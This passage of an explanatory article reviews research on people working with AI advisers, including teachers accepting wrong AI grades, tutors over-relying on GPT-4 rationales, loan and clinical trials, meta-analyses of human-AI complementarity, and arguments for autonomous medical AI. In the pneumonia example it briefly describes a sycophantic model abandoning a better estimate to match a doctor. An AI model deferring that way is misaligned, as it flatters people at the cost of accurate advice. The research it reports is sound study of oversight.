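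The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more in the harsh version. With either label, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark in the lenient version than in the harsh one.

Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) originally planned to recruit 600 teachers and measure how close each teacher's mark was to the first marker's, according to their registration of the experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. For marks between 5 and the fair mark, this measure gives the same information as the fairness gap, so the change probably matters little.

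### Does strictness look like competence?

After entering a mark, teachers rated the first marker's ability, fairness, intentions and sense of responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so they total more than 100%. The researchers conclude that teachers let a strict AI mark stand when they see the system as competent and accountable. "When it’s being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

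The paper's other results don't fit this explanation very well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by less when the mark was harsh. Strictness may therefore have improved the AI's reputation, but if teachers still thought it less able than a colleague, it should not have influenced them more. Megalokonomou acknowledged this puzzle in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), saying that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. The ratings also came after the marking, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated the first marker more highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

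The teachers showed no sign of deferring to the AI's lenient marks. This counts against the simpler explanation that they assume a computer can add up, because that assumption should have led them to defer to lenient marks too.

The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among other teachers. Megalokonomou worries that the keenest users of AI might be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

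The teachers saw the AI's mark but no reasons for it. The exercise itself listed the correct parts, and that list contradicted the mark. A real marking tool would usually give reasons, which might have exposed the mistake ("four parts correct, 5/10") or made the wrong mark more convincing ("the answers lack depth").

### Written reasons for judging a tutor's praise

A smaller American study gives some idea of what a rationale might do. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge replies in which a tutor praised a pupil for solving a maths problem. Everyone first read guidelines that define good praise as specific and recognising effort, so "good job" fails. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided which replies passed.

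Of the 95 participants, 47 were trained tutors and 48 were online workers. Each judged 20 replies without AI and 20 in each of four conditions that showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasons, with highlighted words, or with both. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 was right about exactly 16 of every 20.

| Support | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: online workers | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong: tutors | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong: online workers | Wrong when GPT-4 was right: tutors | Wrong when GPT-4 was right: online workers |
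|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 72.9% | 76.8% | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

No group reached the 80% accuracy that GPT-4 achieved alone, so the pairs again did not show complementarity. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlights had no clear effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both added several seconds to judgements that otherwise took about six or seven.

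Adding written reasons to the verdict led the tutors to make about 0.8 fewer mistakes in the 16 cases where GPT-4 was right, and about 0.4 more in the four where it was wrong. At these rates, the reasons would have made the tutors less accurate overall if GPT-4 had been right less than about 64% of the time.

Some of the apparent over-reliance was error that people would have made anyway, as in the Spanish trial of simulated consultations. Without any AI, people misjudged about half of the replies that GPT-4 got wrong. Seeing GPT-4's verdict raised that error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online workers.

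Tutors rejected correct advice more often than online workers did, and wrong advice slightly more often too. Because GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, this lowered their overall accuracy. The tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better than the online workers, so the result may not be the paradox of expertise that Chen and colleagues describe. The tutors may have been more confident than the online workers without having better judgement. Experienced teachers marking their own subject might have better grounds for overriding a model.

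AI explanations may be more useful for writing comments than for choosing marks. Written explanations improved educators' feedback but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their marking, according to *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a summary by the software vendor Claire Labs of a study by Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found that 117 teachers left about 80% of 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback unedited. Good feedback needs no editing, so that figure alone doesn't show that the teachers were careless.

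Two registered trials should provide more direct evidence about marks. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have 1,500 teachers mark short pieces of work with no AI, with an AI mark, or with the same mark plus some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI marks would be wrong, so the trial could show whether the rationale helps teachers tell correct marks from wrong ones. It was due to end in January 2026.

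The other trial, described in *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), concerns prejudice. The plan was to give 3,000 teachers a real pupil's handwritten answers under different names. A third of the teachers would work alone, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant trained to be either fair or harsh. An assistant could reduce a teacher's bias or add its own. Education Week (2026) describes a study in which AI feedback on the same essays changed with the pupil's stated background, and more often urged pupils of colour to "polish" their writing. The teacher bias trial was due to end in July 2026, but no results from either trial appear to be public as of early December.

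### What a mark is supposed to reward

The Greek experiment defined the fair mark as two points for each correct part, which may partly explain why teachers left lenient marks too high. A teacher who gives 4 to a pupil with one correct answer may have missed the error or may think that four serious attempts deserve something, but the fairness gap counts the mark as a mistake in both cases.

Marking combines domain judgements about the work with normative judgements about what should count:

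| | Domain judgement | Normative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Does this source support the pupil's claim? | Should misreading it cost one mark or three? |
| Progress | Is this essay better organised than the last one? | Should improvement raise the mark, or only appear in the comment? |
| Effort | Did the pupil attempt every part? | Does a failed attempt deserve any credit? |
| Circumstances | How many lessons did the pupil miss through illness? | Should the mark allow for those lessons? |

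A model can help with the first column if it has the relevant information, though it rarely has a record of the lessons a pupil missed. The second column depends on the purpose of the mark. A university choosing between applicants needs marks that mean the same thing for everyone, which is a reason to leave out effort and illness, but a teacher might include them to encourage a discouraged pupil to keep trying.

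Several Greek teachers raised this in their comments. One asked whether AI could take account of a pupil's illness, or of lessons lost because the teacher was away. Another described a girl from Egypt whose family would marry her off at 12 if the school held her back. About three-quarters of the comments with reservations about AI marking concerned ethical problems like these, and the rest concerned technical limits. More accurate marking would not answer the ethical objections. But a teacher's discretion has drawbacks too, because pupils get no allowance for troubles the teacher doesn't know about.

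The purpose of an assessment also affected how teachers used AI in a seven-week pilot in Washington state. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 teachers used a platform that wrote comments and proposed scores for 936 pieces of pupils' work. Teachers generally valued the comments as a first draft but distrusted the scores. On a test worth 10 points, the platform marked some pupils out of 10 and others out of 20. It also deducted points for things not in the *rubric*, the list of criteria and what each is worth. One teacher's pupils could not understand why such positive comments came with a low score.

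The teachers were happiest using AI for *formative* assessment, which helps a pupil improve. For *summative* assessment, which records what the pupil has achieved, they wanted to decide the marks themselves. A harsh comment on a draft does limited damage because the pupil can argue with it or revise the work, whereas a final mark can affect the pupil for years. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 11- and 12-year-olds who received only comments were more motivated and performed better than those who received grades, with or without comments. For practice work, a teacher could therefore use the model's comments and discard its score.

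One science teacher asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, and every pupil said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, although the teacher thought the AI's feedback was better. Their objection was about who reads the work, so a more accurate model would not remove it. The evidence comes from volunteers using one platform, and only 13 of the 19 returned the survey. Of those, 57% found the AI's feedback clear and useful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading.

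### Marking essays without an agreed answer

Teachers can rarely work out a fair mark for an essay by counting. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers agreed poorly with each other on physics essays. The human markers gave an average mark of 66, while AI markers averaged 52 without a marking scheme and 54 with one. When the AI markers also saw five human-marked essays, ranging from weak to strong, their average rose to 64.

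The examples taught the AI how generous to be, but a similar average doesn't show that it could tell a good essay from a bad one. The result also suggests that models may often mark harshly when schools give them no examples, and harsh marks were the kind that Greek teachers more readily accepted from AI. Schools would have to check this, since *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution.

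### Challenging one essay criterion by criterion

Suppose a 15-year-old writes a history essay on why English seaside towns grew so quickly in the nineteenth century. The rubric has four criteria worth five marks each. The teacher reads the essay first and gives it 16 out of 20. A model that hasn't seen the teacher's marks gives it 9, with a short rationale for each criterion.

| Criterion | Teacher's first mark | Model's first mark and rationale | Teacher's critique | Final mark |
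|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear argument | 4 | 4: names railways as the main cause and returns to them at the end | None, since both passages are there | 4 |
| Accurate evidence | 4 | 2: wrongly says that the London to Brighton railway opened in 1841 | It did open in 1841 | 4 |
| Other causes | 4 | 1: discusses no cause except railways | The fourth paragraph is about bank holidays | 3 |
| Written English | 4 | 2: contains eleven spelling mistakes | The count is right, but the department deducts at most one mark for spelling | 4 |
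| Total | 16 | 9 | | 15 |

The railway date is a domain question that the teacher can settle by looking it up. The missing paragraph is also a domain question, but here the exchange leads to corrections of both marks. The model raises its mark to 3 because the essay does discuss bank holidays. Its reply also points out something the teacher had overlooked, that the essay never compares the importance of bank holidays with that of the railways, which the rubric requires for a 4. The teacher then lowers the mark from 4 to 3.

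Spelling is different because the teacher and the model both count eleven mistakes but deduct different numbers of marks for them. The model was not given the department's rule, so the teacher should override the mark and add the rule to the model's instructions.

The teacher also notices that the pupil's last essay scored 10. The new mark of 15 goes into a report that compares pupils, so the teacher leaves it unchanged and praises the improvement in the comment.

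A teacher who questioned only the low marks across a whole class would push marks up even if the model's other marks were already too high, so the 4 for argument needs checking too. Any new rule also has to apply to everyone. If this pupil can lose at most one mark for spelling, the teacher must go back to the other essays that lost more. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends comparing similar answers across a class to find inconsistent marks, and asking the model for evidence on each criterion as well as a score. It also suggests testing a strict and a generous policy on partly correct answers before marking begins. The school still has to choose the policy, but the tests can show how each one changes the marks.

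*The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works in a similar way. It uses GPT-4o to score university essays and gives a rationale for each criterion, and the marker must accept or edit every score. Seven teaching assistants tried it. One said that markers could "almost blindly accept" its scores for language and referencing style, and some still preferred AI for these criteria after learning that it agreed with human markers less on language than on content. Their preference is understandable, given that TUM's *AI as Essay Grader*, which describes a study of older models and 37 teachers in Germany, calls AI helpful with spelling and risky with content. But requiring markers to accept or edit every score doesn't ensure that they read the rationale, and they may read least where they assume the model is reliable.

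Another assistant objected to seeing the AI's score first and wanted a "teacher first" order, as in the history example. This protects the teacher's own view, but the model then saves no time on the first reading. Four of the seven already thought the rationales took too long to read. At four per essay, a class of 30 would have 120 rationales, and reading them for 30 seconds each would add an hour to the marking.

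## Why the cases came out differently

Lending was the only field where a professional and an AI model together clearly made better decisions than either did alone. The trials differed in many ways at once, so no single comparison can explain why, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

| Case | Who explained | Who criticised | What the person knew that the model did not | Cost of checking the advice | Did the pair beat its better member? |
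|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases | Both | Both | Nothing | Moderate | No |
| Scans with step-by-step reasons | Model | Doctor, without a reply | Little or nothing | Moderate | No |
| Imaginary drug with false labels | Nobody | Doctor, by ignoring the label | How earlier patients fared | High, because it meant withholding the drug | Cannot tell: invented advice |
| Funding proposals | Model | Screener, by overriding | Little or nothing | High for the time allowed | Not reported |
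| Microloans with listed factors | Model | Evaluator, by overriding | Little, but read the data differently | Low when factors clashed | Yes |
| Business loans after an interview | Officer, in notes | Officer, by changing the terms | The applicant's answers | High | Beat the model; no test of officers alone |
| Legal research with JudgeGPT | Model, with sources | Judge | The evidence in the case | Low for edits, high for open questions | Not tested |
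| Bail in Dane County | Nobody | Judge, by overriding | What happened in court | Impossible at the time | No, about the same as the judge alone |
| Greek pupils' marks | Nobody | Teacher, by changing the mark | Nothing | Very low | Cannot tell: invented advice |
| Tutors' praise | Model | Tutor, by overriding | Nothing | Low | No |

### The gap in ability

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many others. It covered 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predated chatbots. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), but 0.23 lower than whichever member of the pair was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, summarises the meta-analysis as finding that pairs beat both members when the person was better than the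 AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Compared with the better member alone, pairs also tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The 420 papers barely overlap with the earlier set, but the pattern was the same. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

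The shortfall is less certain than the gain. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, their results varied widely, and leaving out eight outliers shrank the shortfall to 0.20. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the standard also sets the standard slightly too high. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The 2026 analysis found that human-AI pairs outperformed unaided people by the most when the AI was the stronger member. The 2024 result looks opposite because it used a different baseline. A doctor can improve a great deal with a much better model and still perform worse than the model alone, as happened in the diagnosis trials.

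Reviews of medicine agree on the direction but are less precise. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of language models by June 2025, and only two of them measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. The pooled estimate from those two was that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is wide enough to include both a large improvement and a large decline.

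The gap in ability between people and AI cannot fully explain why the cases came out differently. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, the default rate was about half as high when the AI decided alone as when people decided alone, yet people working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and a model together make fewer errors than either would alone, assuming they keep any answer they agree on. When the person overrides the model, they must correct more errors than they cause by rejecting right answers. The model's advice must also correct more of the person's errors than it causes. In the 100-case example near the start, the person's overrides corrected four errors and caused five, so the pair failed the first condition. They met the second, because the model's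 advice corrected 12 errors and caused three.

A stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct, and a large gap in ability may also discourage people from looking for them. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this in seven clinical case studies and call it the "dominance trap". But they found that a pair could succeed despite some automation bias if the doctor and the model tended to make different errors.

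In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments designed so that people and AI would make different errors. The 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems faced questions that suited neither people nor AI alone. The players on each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and reasons from two AI teammates before making a final choice. The teams did better than either people or AI alone, and even reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AI had it at first. But when one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the players, they failed to adopt the right one from the other teammate 64.5% of the time.

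### Private information and cheap checks

Professionals can spot a model's error when they have information the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The Zhejiang loan officers could learn such facts from their interviews. Doctors working from written cases had no such advantage, because the model received the same text.

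However, the microloan evaluators improved on the AI with the same facts it had, so private information isn't essential. It isn't always enough, either. Judges in Dane County could hear from defendants, but seeing the tool's scores did not improve their decisions.

Some of the results also fit the idea that pairs do better when checking is easy. An evaluator can spot a contradiction between two loan factors in seconds, and a reader can test an explanation of an LSAT answer against the question. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, argues that pairs often fall short where judgement is subjective and checking takes a lot of effort. But many of the Greek teachers left the wrong total uncorrected, although they only had to add up five marks to check it, and lawyers filed invented citations that they could have looked up in a minute.

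Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation based on whether it seems worth the effort. If so, people will check an AI's output only when checking takes little effort and seems necessary. An evaluator who sees contradictory loan factors has a reason to look again, but a lawyer has no such reason when a citation looks plausible.

### Independent first judgements and time pressure

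Judging the case before seeing the advice is meant to guard against anchoring. The loan evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment did this, as did the quiz players, and both kinds of pair succeeded. But doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did about as well when they saw the model's opinion first. The review of 52 clinical studies found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, but the result counts against making a first judgement a general rule. A first judgement also can't add much if the person has no evidence independent of the AI's.

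Time pressure is the explanation with the least support. Solve's screeners had too little time to read every rationale in full, but nobody tested what they would have done with more time. Pathologists switched to wrong answers equally often with and without a countdown. A proper test would vary both the time allowed and whether the model gave reasons, which none of these trials did.

### Why a good explanation can increase under-reliance

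Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a mathematical model of a person who makes a yes-or-no decision with a machine's advice. The machine is always right on some cases and no better than a coin toss on the others. The person knows how common each type is, but not which type they are facing. They can study the case themselves, but do so only when the gain in accuracy is worth the effort. An explanation gives them an imperfect clue to whether the machine is reliable on this case, which they weigh correctly, but it adds no facts about the case itself.

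Suppose there are 100 cases, and "yes" is the right answer in half of them. The machine is reliable on 50 cases and guesses on the other 50, so it is right in about 75. A person who studies a case has an 80% chance of getting it right. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| How often the explanation correctly signals the machine's reliability | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Right decisions |
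|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 18.3 | 1.7 | 80 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 3.3 | 85 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 90 |

With a perfect explanation, the person knows which 50 cases to trust and copies the machine's right answer in all of them. In the other 50, where the machine guesses at random, they ignore it and get 40 right. The machine is right in five of the ten they get wrong, and those five count as rejecting right advice. With a useless explanation, the person leans towards the machine's answer in every case, so they rarely reject right advice but often follow wrong advice. Better explanations therefore improve decisions overall but increase under-reliance, because a person who ignores an unreliable machine will sometimes ignore a correct guess.

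In this example, the explanation has to be right about the machine more than 60% of the time before it changes any decisions, although a weaker one does save the person some effort. *Beyond the Black Box* also warns that a more informative explanation can increase mental effort when the person is short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the machine, which is when they most need help.

People in several of the trials did not behave as this model describes. Written reasons led the tutors to follow wrong advice more often and reject correct advice less often, the opposite of what the model predicts. Perhaps GPT-4's reasons sounded equally convincing whether its advice was right or wrong, and the tutors still took them as a sign that the advice was reliable. The loan factors fit the model's assumptions better, because contradictions between them were a useful sign that the algorithm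 might be wrong.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Two parties can also learn from each other without giving reasons. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two perfect reasoners who start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence. He proved that their estimates must be equal if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Later researchers showed that the pair can reach equal estimates by taking turns stating them.

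Because no doctor reasons perfectly, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only a form of *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Each party's estimates must be calibrated for every combination of its own current estimate and the other party's last one. Past records can show whether they are.

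Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A model reads their blood tests, which are positive for 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The doctor looks for a sign in how the patient breathes, which isn't in the model's data. It is present in 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of the others. If the tests and the sign vary independently within each group, the records look like this:

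| Blood tests | Doctor's sign | Patients | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Present | 325 | 92% |
| Positive | Absent | 175 | 57% |
| Negative | Present | 175 | 43% |
| Negative | Absent | 325 | 8% |

A patient has positive tests but not the sign. The model estimates an 80% chance of pneumonia. The doctor alone would have said 25%, but knows from past cases that 57% of patients like this have pneumonia, and so replies "57%". The doctor would have replied "92%" if the sign were present, so the model can infer that it is absent. The model then changes its estimate to 57%, matching the doctor's.

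A standard measure of a forecast's error is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting pneumonia as 1 and no pneumonia as 0. Exchanging estimates in this way reduces the error from 0.16 for the model alone to 0.13. Agreement by itself is not evidence of accuracy, however, because the doctor and the model also agree when one simply defers to the other. If the doctor defers and repeats "80%", the doctor's observation is lost and the error stays at 0.16. If the doctor insists on 25% and a sycophantic model gives way, the error is 0.19, the same as relying on the doctor's estimates alone.

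The deferring doctor even passes the calibration test, because 80% of the patients given an estimate of 80% do have pneumonia. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition. Whatever the two latest estimates are, a party must predict as well as the best rule it could have built from its own information. The deferring doctor fails this condition because the breathing sign would still separate patients with a 92% chance of pneumonia from those with a 57% chance.

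Exchanging estimates can also miss information that is useful only in combination. Suppose patients react badly if they have taken exactly one of two drugs, and half of all patients have taken each drug, independently of the other. The doctor has a patient's record for one drug, and the model has it for the other. Both estimate the risk at 50% and agree at once, although the two records together would show for certain whether the patient will react badly. The 2025 guarantee rests on an assumption that rules out this case: whenever the combined information is useful, at least one party's share is useful by itself. If the doctor and the model gave reasons, they could tell each other which drugs the patient had taken.

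Under the 2024 paper's guarantee, estimates could also take up to 1,000 turns to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. The pneumonia example needed only three, but a busy doctor would want a much lower limit.

### Would models do better without doctors?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that letting an AI model decide alone will soon be the better choice for some medical work. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* covers five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that a doctor who corrects a consistently better model will probably make its results worse. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills.

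Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. It also describes a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose doctors adjusted the dose took more than 56 days. The trial is especially persuasive because it involved real patients, but it concerned one narrow decision whose effects show up quickly in blood sugar readings.

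Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other evidence comes from simulations. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, which probably strengthens the case for autonomy.

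In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that better performance on a task does not guarantee healthier patients. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which recorded decisions improved but patients did not clearly benefit. That is a good reason to measure patients' health directly. But the Kenyan tool only advised clinical officers, so the trial did not test how a model would do alone.

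The size of the doctors' disadvantage also depends on how they work with the model. It was much smaller with the customised system that Everett and colleagues tested than with an ordinary chatbot.

The prediction is most convincing when someone has already collected the relevant facts and the answer can be scored. A doctor might still examine the patient and gather those facts, then leave the diagnosis to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they describe this as a hypothesis to test.

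### Questions that accuracy does not settle

Even with a perfectly calibrated estimate, someone still has to choose a cut-off, as a bank does for default risk. In the pneumonia example, a hospital that treats everyone with at least a 50% chance would treat exactly the patients with positive tests, with or without the doctor's help. If the drug had serious side effects and the cut-off were 70%, using the doctor's sign would spare 175 of those patients the treatment. Patients may disagree about the right cut-off, and more accurate predictions cannot replace their choice. But a model could ask each patient and apply the answer, so this is not in itself an argument for keeping a doctor.

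Accountability is a separate problem. Chan distinguishes two reasons for wanting an explanation: to combine the model's prediction with one's own knowledge, and to check whether something like race affected the decision. Only the second reason would remain if a model became so accurate that nobody could improve on it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that explaining decisions is what ultimately matters, and that this is possible even with an opaque system if it has the right role. For example, a bank that uses an opaque model to estimate risk could still explain its cut-off and which facts it allows the model to use.

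John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That may be true today, but patients could change their minds if models produce better results. Emanuel himself, along with Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter, wants autonomous systems to be licensed in a similar way to doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A licensing body could withdraw a model that harmed patients, but the law would still have to settle who compensates them, because liability rules currently assume that a clinician is supervising.
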